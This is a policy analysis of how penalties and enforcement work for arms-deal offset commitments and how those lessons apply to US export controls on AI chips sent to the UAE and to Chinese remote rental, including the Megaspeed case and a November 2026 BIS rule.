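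Penalties for missed offset commitments vary widely. Poland's 1999 offset law made a seller liable for 100 percent of whatever it failed to deliver. India's 2012 guidelines charge 5 percent of each year's shortfall, carry the unmet amount forward, and cap total penalties at 20 percent of the obligation while the main contract is running. South Africa's 1999 arms contracts limited penalties to about 10 percent of the purchase price. Because the expected benefits from the offsets were almost four times that price, the maximum penalty was less than 3 percent of the promised benefits, a lower rate than India's 5 percent.

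A government can also exclude a defaulting company from later tenders. Magahy and colleagues recommend this and suggest that governments recognize each other's blacklists, which would make exclusion far more costly for the company. But only a few companies make advanced fighters or submarines, and each knows that a government that excludes it may have to pay the others more or accept a weapon that its armed forces like less.

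In practice, governments often just give the seller more time to meet its commitments. This can be sensible, since an offset runs for years and a local partner may go bankrupt. But it can also let a seller replace a difficult project with an easy one after it has won the contract. Neither side has much reason to object. According to Magahy and colleagues, an arms maker's reputation depends on how well it delivers the weapons. The failure of an offset comes to light only years later, they say, and governments may think mainly about the short term. They add that in an extreme case the two sides may collude to release the seller from its commitments.

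### When default pays

Suppose a company has delivered its aircraft and still owes $100 million in offset credit. It could meet the obligation by ordering $100 million of parts from local firms, but its usual suppliers would charge $80 million for the same parts. Fulfilling the obligation therefore costs it $20 million. If the company cares only about profit, it will default when:

cost of fulfilling > (penalty × chance of paying it) + expected loss of future profit

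The table applies this to several penalties. The last column shows how much future profit the company would have to risk losing before it chose to fulfill the obligation.

| Penalty, as share of the shortfall | Chance of paying | Expected penalty | Future profit needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 50% | $2.5 million | $17.5 million |
| 10% | 50% | $5 million | $15 million |
| 25% | 100% | $25 million | None |
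| 100% | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| 100% | 50% | $50 million | None |

Future sales can matter more than the penalty. If the company hopes to win another $1 billion contract from the same government at a 10 percent profit, and defaulting would cut its chance of winning from 40 to 30 percent, defaulting costs it $10 million in expected profit. That still wouldn't be enough to make it meet its commitment under either of the first two penalties. A buyer that has finished modernizing its air force has even less influence, because it won't need new fighters for decades.

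A moderate penalty that the buyer always collects also works better than a severe one it rarely collects. If the chance of having to pay were 10 percent, even Poland's rate would leave the company in this example undecided. Bidders who expect to pay a severe penalty will also raise their prices.

Companies that default on an offset will probably have charged for it already, as Magahy and colleagues argue. If a company added the offset's $20 million cost to the price of its aircraft, then defaulted and paid a $5 million penalty, it would keep $15 million for work it never did. Their study recommends that governments ask every bidder for two prices, one with the offset and one without. Officials could also use the difference to estimate how large a penalty they need, provided the bidders were honest about their costs.

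A company may find it cheaper to get offset credit without doing the work than to fulfill its commitment or default. It can buy invoices from local firms for unrelated business and present them as offsets, or bribe an official to approve credit for nothing. Multipliers, the factors that convert spending into credit, make this easier if an official can set them project by project. With a multiplier of ten, a $10 million project covers a $100 million shortfall, and no default appears in the accounts.

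### India's audit

The best measurements of default come from India. The Comptroller and Auditor General, the national auditor, examined the country's offset program and reported to parliament in September 2020. These are the auditor's totals as ThePrint reported them, converted into billions of rupees:

| | Billion rupees | Share of the amount due |
|---|---:|---:|
| Promised in 46 contracts, 2005 to March 2018 | 664.3 | |
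| Due by December 2018 | 192.2 | 100% |
| Claimed by sellers | 114.0 | 59% |
| Accepted by the defense ministry | 54.6 | 28% |

The promises were worth about $9 billion at the exchange rate of the time. The ministry had accepted 28 percent of what was due by then. That is a fairer measure than the 8 percent it had accepted of the total, because most of the work wasn't due yet.

The shortfall arose in two stages. Sellers did not claim on-time completion for 41 percent of the work. The ministry then accepted less than half of what they did claim, and it rejected most of the rest because the claims broke the contracts or the procurement rules. Those rejections count in the ministry's favor because they show that it was checking. A more lenient ministry would have accepted those claims and reported a much better result.

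India collected little of what it imposed in offset penalties. Baruah (2020), in *In 6 years, just 0.45% fine recovered from foreign vendors*, reports that India imposed 6.6 billion rupees in penalties over six years, almost three-quarters of them on air force deals. By May 2019 it had recovered 30 million rupees, or 0.45 percent. The defense ministry said it had recovered 8.7 percent, but the auditor stood by the lower figure.

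India imposed penalties equal to 4.8 percent of the 138 billion rupees that were due but not accepted, close to the 5 percent rate in its guidelines. The periods don't match exactly, so this is only a rough check. On the same basis, a company with a $100 million shortfall would actually have paid about $22,000 by the auditor's count, or $420,000 by the ministry's, which is less than almost any real project would have cost.

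One reason was bureaucratic. The accounts office had to calculate each penalty and the ministry's head of acquisitions had to approve it, but in most cases either the accounts office never reported the amount or the offset department didn't send it complete documents. The other reason was that India had put the offset in a separate contract from the purchase, so the obligation had "almost become optional", in the auditor's words. Sellers made promises to win the main contract and later raised new issues that delayed the work. According to the Free Press Journal, the auditor also found no case in which a foreign company had transferred high technology to Indian industry.

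According to Mathew (2020), in *Defence offset policy performance dismal*, sellers had until 2024 to fulfill about 550 billion rupees of outstanding commitments. Finishing on time would have required about 90 billion rupees of work a year, but they had claimed only 114 billion in total over the thirteen years to 2018.

India issued a new procurement procedure days after the auditor's report. The timing was probably a coincidence, since such documents take months to draft. The procedure dropped offsets when India buys from a foreign government or invites only one supplier to bid. For other contracts, it barred sellers from meeting their offset obligations through civil infrastructure and offered multipliers of 3 or 4 for critical technology, as Spindel describes. These changes reduce the number of obligations and steer the remaining ones towards the defense industry, but they don't make India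 any better at collecting penalties when sellers break their commitments.

### South Africa, Portugal and Greece

South Africa approved the purchase of warships, submarines and aircraft in December 1999 for 30 billion rand, then about $4.8 billion. According to Magahy and colleagues, early estimates were that the offsets would bring in 111 billion rand and create 65,000 jobs over eight to fourteen years. They give no verified total for what the offsets delivered, but they cite one study that doubted whether the country as a whole would benefit and another that found limited job creation and substantial hidden costs. A commission of inquiry concluded in 2016 that the offsets had substantially materialized, but a South African court set aside its findings in 2019 because the commission had failed to investigate properly.

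In the submarine competition, evaluators gave a high score to the largest offset project, and this affected which company won. Nine years later, the project was still unfinished. Magahy and colleagues conclude that a seller can often change its offset after the award, when it is usually too late for the government to choose another bidder. A bidder therefore gains by proposing something spectacular and replacing it later. South African officials were also accused of giving offset work to companies in which they had an interest. Government investigators found improper conduct by some officials but none by the government as a whole.

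In Portugal the dispute was about additionality, or whether the business would have happened anyway. The country ordered two submarines in 2004, with a €1.2 billion offset contract. Investigators became suspicious of €30 million in payments to an intermediary. Prosecutors later charged three German executives and seven Portuguese citizens with fraud and forgery over car-industry projects worth €86 million. They alleged that members of a Portuguese consortium had developed the projects by themselves, and that the consortium then let the submarine supplier claim them as offsets in return for a fee. A Lisbon court acquitted all ten defendants in 2014.

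The numbers still illustrate how cheap such a scheme could be. The projected fee was €1 million, or about 1.2 cents per euro of credit. At that rate, the company in the earlier example would pay $1.2 million to get rid of a $100 million obligation, compared with $20 million to fulfill it. Relabelled business is also hard to detect. An inspector visiting the factory would find real workers making real parts, and would have to show that the work would have been done without the offset. The same difficulty arises with American data centers that Emirati funds had planned to finance before the 2025 agreement.

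Greece suddenly started to enforce offset rules that it had long neglected. Until 2009 it routinely let sellers extend their deadlines while the contract was in force. Then the defense ministry refused further extensions, stopped accepting some claims for credit, and began to call in performance bonds on every offset behind schedule. Magahy and colleagues report that this could affect more than $1 billion of contracts.

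Companies complained that the Greek ministry ignored extension requests sent before their deadlines. Some said they would not bid on Greek tenders until the law changed. The penalty money was to go to the pension funds of officers in whichever service had bought the weapons. Critics objected that Greece was giving up industrial development to pay for pensions and cover a budget shortfall during the financial crisis.

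The Greek case is good evidence that performance bonds give a buyer real power, since Greece could start collecting without the sellers' agreement. It is much weaker evidence that such penalties get offsets delivered, because a seller can only take a penalty into account if it expects, when signing the contract, that the penalty will be enforced. These sellers had planned under a government that granted extensions, and many were already late by the time the policy changed.

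### Three corruption risks

Transparency International's study describes three ways offsets can serve corruption. An offset can help persuade a government to buy a weapon it doesn't need. It can influence the choice between bidders in ways that outsiders can't see. And the seller can use offset projects to repay officials who helped it.

Offsets can distort a government's decision to buy arms without an initial secret payment. A politician whose region or business friends would gain from a new factory may become convinced that the country needs submarines. The seller's government may even suggest a project that it knows will please influential people. A bidder might also include an investment that benefits the procurement officer who scores the bids. Repayment can come years later, through an offset project with an unusually large profit margin. The local firm keeps part of the profit and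 passes the rest to the official.

A bribe is easier to hide in an offset than in a direct payment. Auditors examine offsets less closely than the weapons contracts they accompany. Offsets also involve brokers, consultants and local firms, any of whom can pass on money, and the projects are often so technical that outsiders can't tell what they should cost. Magahy and colleagues found no explicit mention of offsets in any code of conduct at the ten largest defense companies.

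Most of the cases they describe rest on allegations and press reports, and they note that few prosecutions have resulted from offsets. But American law does punish bribes that a company pays through a third party, and Irwin and colleagues advise arms makers to vet offset partners and keep a right to audit them. In a compute deal the buyer makes the investment, so any favors would go to people in the supplier state, where officials grant access to chips.

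### Offsets that delivered

Some sellers have kept their offset promises without much enforcement because they needed the work themselves. The Lynx helicopter's manufacturer, for example, needed South Korea's engines and would have had helicopters it couldn't finish if the Korean work had gone badly. Magahy and colleagues argue that direct offsets, which contribute to the weapon itself, generally have this advantage. When an offset is unrelated to the weapon, the seller can let it fail and still deliver on the main contract.

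Unrelated projects can also succeed. Saudi Arabia's Al Yamamah arms deals with Britain led to a sugar refinery with Tate & Lyle and a pharmaceutical plant with Glaxo. Indonesia and China used purchases of civilian airliners to win work from Airbus and Boeing for local assembly plants. In Malaysia, the British arms maker BAE Systems sponsored a postgraduate cybersecurity program as part of a sale of naval guns, according to Spindel.

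These projects were in very different industries, but in most of them the company responsible for the work could expect to gain from it after the obligation ended. A sugar company wants to sell sugar in Saudi Arabia, and an aircraft maker wants to please a country that will buy hundreds more airliners. The Malaysian program was an exception, but it was small, specific and easy to check, since a checker only had to confirm that a university offered a course. The arms makers also rarely had to create an industry from nothing. They brought in firms that already knew the business or worked with local firms that had the necessary skills.

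A seller can fulfill its offset commitment and still leave the buyer worse off if the buyer asked for the wrong thing. Magahy and colleagues summarize a collection of twenty case studies, edited by the economists Jurgen Brauer and Paul Dunne, which concluded that offsets generally made weapons more expensive, created few lasting jobs and transferred little significant technology.

### How representative the cases are

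The known failures may not be typical, because offset contracts are usually secret and those that become public tend to be the ones that drew prosecutors or journalists. Magahy and colleagues chose South Africa, Portugal and Greece because public information was available. A company that completes its projects faces no scandal that would force it to explain them, and it may not want competitors to know what it offered.

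India is less affected by this problem. Its auditor examined the whole program about a decade after it started, including contracts that had caused no scandal. However, the government restricted public access to the full report, according to NewsClick, and most press coverage relied on a short statement from the auditor. The totals are therefore more reliable than any explanation of why particular companies failed.

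American companies' own reports are more favorable. From 1993 to 2015, they claimed credits equal to about 80 percent of the obligations they took on, and some of the rest wasn't due yet. But if a company had bought invoices from a local firm, the deal would still have been recorded as a success. The true rate of fulfillment probably lies somewhere between India's 28 percent and the American 80 percent, and it must vary widely between buyers. The scandals are good evidence of how sellers evade their obligations, but not of how often they do so.

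### What predicts fulfillment

Nobody has tested statistically which terms make sellers keep their promises. The cases and the default calculation nevertheless point to some features that seem to matter for any side commitment, whether it comes from an arms maker or a state that wants chips. They are in rough order of importance:

1. The party that made the promise would gain from keeping it even if there were no penalty. This is the most useful feature because it works without an inspector. It also has a drawback: the more profitable a project is, the more likely it would have happened anyway.

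2. The other party still controls something valuable when the promise falls due. This could be a last installment, a bond or an export license. India gave up this advantage by separating the offset from the purchase. The United States had it in 2025, when it reportedly held back chip licenses until the UAE firmed up its investment plans.

3. The expected cost of default is higher than the cost of fulfillment. To judge this, officials need to know what the promise costs to keep and how often they have collected penalties in the past. The rate in the contract is a poor guide by itself.

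4. The contract states what counts, from what starting date, and in what unit. Without a baseline, the seller can claim existing business. It should also say what happens if the seller wants to substitute another project, because a bidder who can do so freely has little reason to propose a realistic one.

5. Whoever certifies the work has nothing to gain from approving it, and publishes the results. A minister who announced the deal is a bad choice, and so is an official with friends in the local firm.

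6. Someone is able to do the work. Magahy and colleagues quote an industry complaint that governments treat the design of offsets as an exercise in "economic fantasy". If the local industry can't absorb the technology, a penalty will raise the price of the deal without producing the result.

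## How chips and computing time reach excluded users

A host that lets an excluded company use its chips may leave no visible sign of it, because the building, the racks and the electricity bill look much the same whether the customer is a Kenyan bank or a Chinese AI developer. This can make the breach harder to spot than an arms maker's neglect of an offset, which might leave a promised factory unbuilt.

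### Resale, subsidiaries and rental

Some chips reach China by resale. A company in a country where suppliers can sell more freely buys servers, tells the exporter that they will stay there, and then resells them to buyers in China. The exporter may be complicit or may have been misled by the paperwork. In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department said that, under the Trump administration, prosecutors had charged seventeen defendants in six investigations over alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors.

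A Chinese company can also buy chips through a subsidiary abroad. Exporters have needed a license to sell advanced chips to such subsidiaries since November 2023, although some were unsure of this for a year after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed the requirement but let "bona fide" data center operators keep using chips they already had "until further notice". A subsidiary that bought chips during that year may therefore have been able to keep using them.

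BIS left a similar gap in its blacklist. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses at least half owned by them, but then suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a single H100 could still rent thousands of them, because BIS didn't consider providing computing capacity over a network to be an export. BIS issued that opinion in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stay in Malaysia or the UAE, while the customer sends data and gets back results, which can include the weights of a finished model.

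Chinese companies realized early that they could rent computing time instead of importing chips. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the speech recognition company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls the cloud "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips.

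The scale of smuggling and rental is hard to establish. The criminal charges cover only the alleged smuggling that investigators found. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $2 billion would buy 50,000 chips. That is more than the 35,000 that Commerce first allowed G42, though the smuggled chips were probably older on average. Rental is difficult to count even partially, because providers needed no license and so left no license records.

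### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). It is also suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China by reselling them. The rental was generally legal at the time, but sending the chips to China without a license would have been illegal.

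The US Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed the outline of the investigation. Commerce opened it in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later led a criminal investigation. When the two departments issued their joint statement, seventeen months after the inspection, Justice announced no charges against Megaspeed.

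The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore police looked into suspected false declarations over server purchases and found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offense. But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Investigations of Megaspeed and six other people continue. Megaspeed says that Huang left in August 2025 and that its business is "legitimate and lawful".

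The reported sums are still allegations. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Huang helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed and that some of the chips may have gone to China. A headline displayed with The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* refers to more than $7 billion in sales to China. These figures may measure different things, and "sales to China" could include chips that stayed in Malaysia for Chinese customers to rent. At $40,000 per chip, the sums would buy about 300,000 and 175,000 chips.

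Several news organizations have also reported suspicions that Huang was spying for Beijing. Reuters could not verify them, and Beijing rejects them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to her. The joint statement contained no accusation against Nvidia. Megaspeed's ultimate ownership matters more for export law. If its ultimate parent was Chinese, exporters needed a license for any advanced chips they sent it after November 2023, even if the chips never left Malaysia. The two departments have not said whether the parent was Chinese.

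The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed for at least five months when Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said Commerce was late to restrict the sales. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, officials had enough information to act and chose to wait. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that Democrats on two House committees asked Lutnick for records by 1 December, including on whether anyone had halted the inquiry.

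### The rule of 19 November 2026

A week after Jensen Huang's resignation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted remote rental of advanced chips with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This interim final rule takes effect at once while the agency collects comments. Unusually, BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

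The rule regulates the chips instead of the rental contract. An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go into an overseas data center that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia. It applies wherever the overseas data center is, so an exporter would need a license to supply new chips to a data center in Norway for this use. Johnson mistakenly describes the rule as covering data centers located in embargoed countries.

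Morrison Foerster explains several provisions that make the control harder to avoid:

- BIS adds together "linked" data centers, meaning sites whose networks let them share work and data as a single system.
- A change of use counts. If an operator imported chips for local customers and later wants to rent them to Chinese ones above the limit, it needs a license, even if it was not the original importer.
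- American chips remain under the control when a manufacturer builds them into a foreign server, however small their share of its value.
- Operators that already provide this much computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users, are exempt if their operators meet reporting and due diligence conditions. The exemption would matter to a company like ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, which needs many chips for recommendations and also develops large AI models.

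The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the eventual customers are. BIS chose these countries because of their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". American companies are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports, so Microsoft could equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, but a Malaysian rival would need one. BIS also threatened consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower status under its export rules.

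### What 12 million units amounts to

The unit is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number, and it comes from *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS uses a chip's highest score across the number formats it supports and controls data center chips that score 4,800 or higher, according to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*.

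Nvidia's specifications give these limits:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips within the 12 million limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

The GB300's score is based on about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. If the score used the chip's 8-bit speed, which is more relevant to training, it would be about 40,000, and the limit would be 300 chips.

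This is a low limit. The 760 H100s would draw about one megawatt, a thousandth of the first phase planned in Abu Dhabi. The Diffusion Rule had let small buyers import up to 26.9 million units a year on the theory, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* puts it, that such amounts "do not present significant national security risks". The new limit is less than half that, though it applies to customers BIS trusts far less. The 30-day training run on 35,000 GB300s described earlier would take more than 14 years on 200 of them.

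Chinese companies can still adapt an existing model or run one for customers below the limit, and better algorithms will let them do more with the same chips. The limit also applies separately to each data center or linked group, so a developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers without any of them needing a license. Slow connections would make it hard to train one large model across those sites, and BIS might treat them as linked if someone tried. A developer could more easily run a finished model at all of them, because each site can serve its own users.

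### Whether the rule reaches G42

The November control should apply to G42, Core42 and the approved American companies in the UAE, although critics of BIS's July 2026 rule for the UAE argued that limits on Chinese remote access had lapsed with G42's individual licenses. The July rule frees G42 from licenses for its own chips, but BIS noted in the Federal Register that approval "does not overcome" the license requirements in part 744 of the export regulations, which include the November control (section 744.24). G42 would therefore need a license to rent more than 200 GB300s, about 0.6 percent of its first 35,000, to Chinese companies.

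The critics had a stronger case between July and November, when general export law didn't stop G42 from renting chips to most Chinese companies. Part 744 already restricted military and weapons uses, and G42 had its own policy against dealing with companies on American blacklists, but most Chinese companies are not on those lists. The law now stops G42 from renting to them above the limit, so the restriction no longer depends on a condition in G42's license or on a voluntary policy.

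The rule may be easier to apply to G42 than to a chipmaker, since G42 deals with its cloud customers directly and can't plausibly claim not to know about a large one. However, G42 now has to decide for itself whether it needs a license, and BIS may learn about a prohibited customer only afterwards, if at all. BIS requires reports from the exporter when an American company equips a site in Malaysia, but those reports are a condition of the five-country exemption, which doesn't cover the UAE.

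Presidential policy could still change the UAE's position more than any of these details. According to EconoTimes, Trump said at a White House briefing on 20 November that the administration was keeping data centers from moving abroad because China would "take all of them". Taken literally, this would end the Abu Dhabi project, but the remark is weak evidence of a new policy because Trump gave no details and admitted he had not briefed officials.

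### Can BIS enforce it?

In export law, "knowledge" of a fact includes awareness of a high probability that it is true or will become true, and BIS can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. Suppose Nvidia sells 5,000 GB300s to an Indian cloud company that serves local banks, and a year later the company rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. Nvidia has broken no rule if it had no reason to expect this. The Indian company needed a license before it changed the use, but to enforce this, BIS has to discover the change and show that the Indian company knew who its customer was.

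Identifying the real customer may be the hardest part. BIS requires chip exporters and data centers to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but a customer can rent through a company registered outside China, with directors who have no obvious connection to the country. Even Singapore's police, who have far greater powers than a cloud provider's compliance department, received inaccurate information about Alice Huang's role at Megaspeed. A provider that asks too many questions may also lose the customer to a competitor.

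The recommender exemption creates a different problem, since chips that rank videos can be switched to training a language model the same day. A provider that doesn't look at its customers' work would have to rely on their word or on indirect signs, such as how much data the chips exchange.

BIS can probably check only a small share of sites, and officers who visit a site won't identify remote customers unless they also examine accounts and logs. In the Megaspeed case, at least five months passed between the start of the investigation and the inspection, even with Singapore's help. Under the November rule, BIS must also handle licenses for five more countries, reports on American companies there, and applications from existing operators within 90 days.

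Operators may be reluctant to apply for a license because doing so would tell BIS about a service that it might regard as a past violation. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS makes "contestable assertions" in the rule about whether earlier services for Chinese companies were legal. An operator that doesn't apply mostly risks losing future chips, which will worry a growing company but may not worry one that has all the chips it needs for the next few years.

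Morrison Foerster, which represents the industry, advises companies to consider using their comments to BIS, due by 19 January 2027, to challenge the threshold and the method for adding sites together. The objection about linked sites is partly convincing, because large cloud companies routinely connect their data centers. A provider with twenty sites might therefore have a single allowance of 760 H100s for all of them, while twenty small providers would have one allowance each. The firm also suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. This would make an audit easier, but it might let an operator claim several allowances.

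The rule leaves another gap inside the United States. It applies to overseas data centers, so a Chinese company could apparently rent thousands of H100s in Texas without being covered, even at a site that Emirati investors financed to fulfill the mirror investment. In a 12 November letter, senators also asked Commerce to address Chinese companies' American subsidiaries, which can use chips without anyone exporting them.

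Congress has considered a broader solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet as well as their export. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, supports giving BIS this power but argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and in November it was still pending in the Senate.

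## What happens when a condition is not met

If BIS discovered that G42 had rented 5,000 GB300s to a Chinese developer, 25 times as many as it may without a license, no published term of the UAE agreement would set a penalty. Soon after the 2025 announcement, Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* listed penalties among the details that the Trump administration had not disclosed and perhaps had not decided. Officials would therefore have to rely on their general powers, which range from delaying a shipment to freezing Emirati assets.

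### Five possible sanctions

The ratings in this table are rough judgments. They assume that the breach is serious but that the UAE remains an American military partner.

| Sanction | When the host feels it | Cost to the United States | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the next shipment | Months to years later | Lost chip sales | High, since Commerce reportedly did it in 2025 |
| Let an approval expire | Months to years after the expiry date | Low, because nobody has to act | Fairly high, unless renewal becomes routine |
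| Revoke a license or approval | At once for undelivered chips, much later for installed ones | A public quarrel with a partner | Moderate |
| Order an American operator to stop service | Within hours or days | Foreign customers' trust in American cloud companies | Moderate, but useless for clusters that G42 runs itself |
| Freeze assets | At once | Losses for American co-investors, and nervous investors elsewhere | Low, except after a flagrant breach |

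Withholding chips worked in 2025 partly because officials could do it quietly. They could leave an application unanswered without accusing anyone, and they could match the length of the delay to the offense. G42 has not needed individual licenses since July 2026, so BIS would now have to publicly remove the company from its approved list. It could do this quickly, because the 2018 law behind the export controls exempts such rules from public consultation and waiting periods. The July rule took effect four days before the Federal Register published it.

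Removing G42 would not cut off the whole country. Emirati government agencies and the approved American companies, which were due to receive about four-fifths of the planned chips, have their own approvals with no expiry date. A ministry could keep buying chips without a license, although G42 could not be one of the users. Removing G42 would therefore harm both the United States and the UAE less than a full cutoff would.

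Revoking a license stops chips that have not yet left but does not bring back those already exported. If someone exported the chips illegally, American export law also forbids anyone who knows of the violation from servicing or using them. Nvidia would obey that rule, but a host that had already decided to defy Washington might not.

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defense think tank RUSI. This precedent is good evidence that Washington will interrupt an American company's service at short notice. But the directive concerned access to models, and BIS has long held that renting out computing time is not an export, so an order to Microsoft or Oracle to stop renting out chips in Abu Dhabi might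 need a different legal basis.

All five sanctions depend on someone noticing the breach. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reported in July that the head of BIS considered the bureau's enforcement side understaffed. G42, like an arms maker deciding whether to default on an offset, would have to multiply the size of each penalty by its likelihood, and the harshest penalties here are also the least likely.

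Officials may also be reluctant to cut off a customer they regard as a success. In March 2026, White House adviser David Sacks argued that selling chips to the UAE had been a turning point in making American technology the dominant standard (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*). If the aim is for other countries to rely on American chips, cutoffs work against it, because each one gives those countries a reason to look for another supplier.

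### After the chips are installed

Before a company digs a mine, it can walk away, so the government offers good terms. Once the mine exists, the company can't move it, and the government can raise taxes or take it over. Political economists call this an "obsolescing bargain." American owners of chips in Abu Dhabi are in a similar position. A 2025 Just Security article said a dissatisfied Gulf government might freeze payments, go back to Chinese suppliers, or try to seize the chips.

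The UAE has sunk costs too. It is paying for land, buildings and power stations that earn little without chips. At 35,000 GB300s per 100 megawatts, the full 5-gigawatt campus would need about 1.75 million chips. The 200 megawatts that G42 had almost finished in May 2026 would hold about 70,000, or 4 percent of that total. As long as most of the campus is unbuilt or empty, Washington has more chips left to offer than it has handed over, but its position will weaken as the halls fill up.

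The supplier's leverage will recover somewhat as the chips age. Suppose the host's cluster is half the size of the largest in the world when the supplier cuts it off, and the leading developers double their computing power every year. After one year the host's cluster is a quarter the size of the leader's, and after three years a sixteenth. A host that wants to stay near the frontier can't go without new chips for long.

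Spare parts matter less. If 5 percent of chips fail each year and the operator can't replace them, a cluster of 35,000 still has about 30,000 after three years. The operator can also strip some machines to repair others. Software falls in between. Nvidia writes the drivers and libraries that let AI programs use its chips, and without updates engineers would struggle to fix security flaws or adopt new methods. Existing programs would keep running, though, and software is easier to copy illegally than chips are to smuggle.

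This kind of pressure is better suited to a commercial dispute, in which the host cares about the next five years, than to stopping a training run.

The pressure also depends on the host having nowhere else to buy chips, and in 2025 it had no real alternative. Just Security's article estimated that China made about 200,000 of Huawei's AI chips in 2024 and would make about 400,000 in 2025, mostly of an older type. The preliminary plan for the UAE allowed up to 500,000 better chips a year. The first planned deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved 3,000. Chinese production has probably grown since, but China also needs the chips at home and, according to TNW, has been considering its own export controls.

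### How the UAE got its approval

G42 started making concessions before it had a large supply of American chips to lose. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, cited the American lead in technology as one reason to drop Chinese partners, according to Fortune (2023). The company then removed its Huawei equipment, and Microsoft invested in April 2024. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* reports that G42 hoped to build 10 to 100 times as much data center capacity as the Microsoft agreement covered.

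How completely G42 broke with China is disputed. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* cites press reports that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to another investment firm. It also repeats second-hand allegations that American intelligence officials caught G42 providing technology that China used to improve its missiles, and that BIS once considered blacklisting the company. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg told a House committee in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough due diligence, G42 had cut its Chinese ties. If BIS did consider blacklisting G42, that threat may have influenced the company as much as the prospect of more chips did.

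Licenses were still slow to arrive after the May 2025 agreement. Commerce reportedly left G42 out of its first approvals that autumn, and a company spokesperson told Semafor that G42 had the protocols to house and own the most advanced chips safely (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025). G42 received its license in November, with "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Two months later, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged Commerce to publish those requirements. Commerce doesn't appear to have done so, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether G42 has ever broken one.

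In February 2026 G42 offered to let Americans monitor its clusters through the common operating picture. It received warm praise and a promise of continued access in return, but neither government has announced a large new license for it.

The breakthrough came with the Iran war. After it began, Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, contacted the White House himself, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by TNW. In July BIS upgraded the UAE, citing its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also linked the decision to the UAE's growing role in Washington's Iran strategy. The Emirati ambassador, Al Otaiba (2026), instead stressed decades of cooperation and the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, which only one other country holds, in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef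 Al Otaiba*.

The rule mentions the UAE's existing export controls but no new promise about AI. Two years of concessions on technology had won the UAE one license for 35,000 chips and a preliminary plan for more. It then seems to have improved its bargaining position by providing military help that Washington urgently needed.

### The April 2027 deadline

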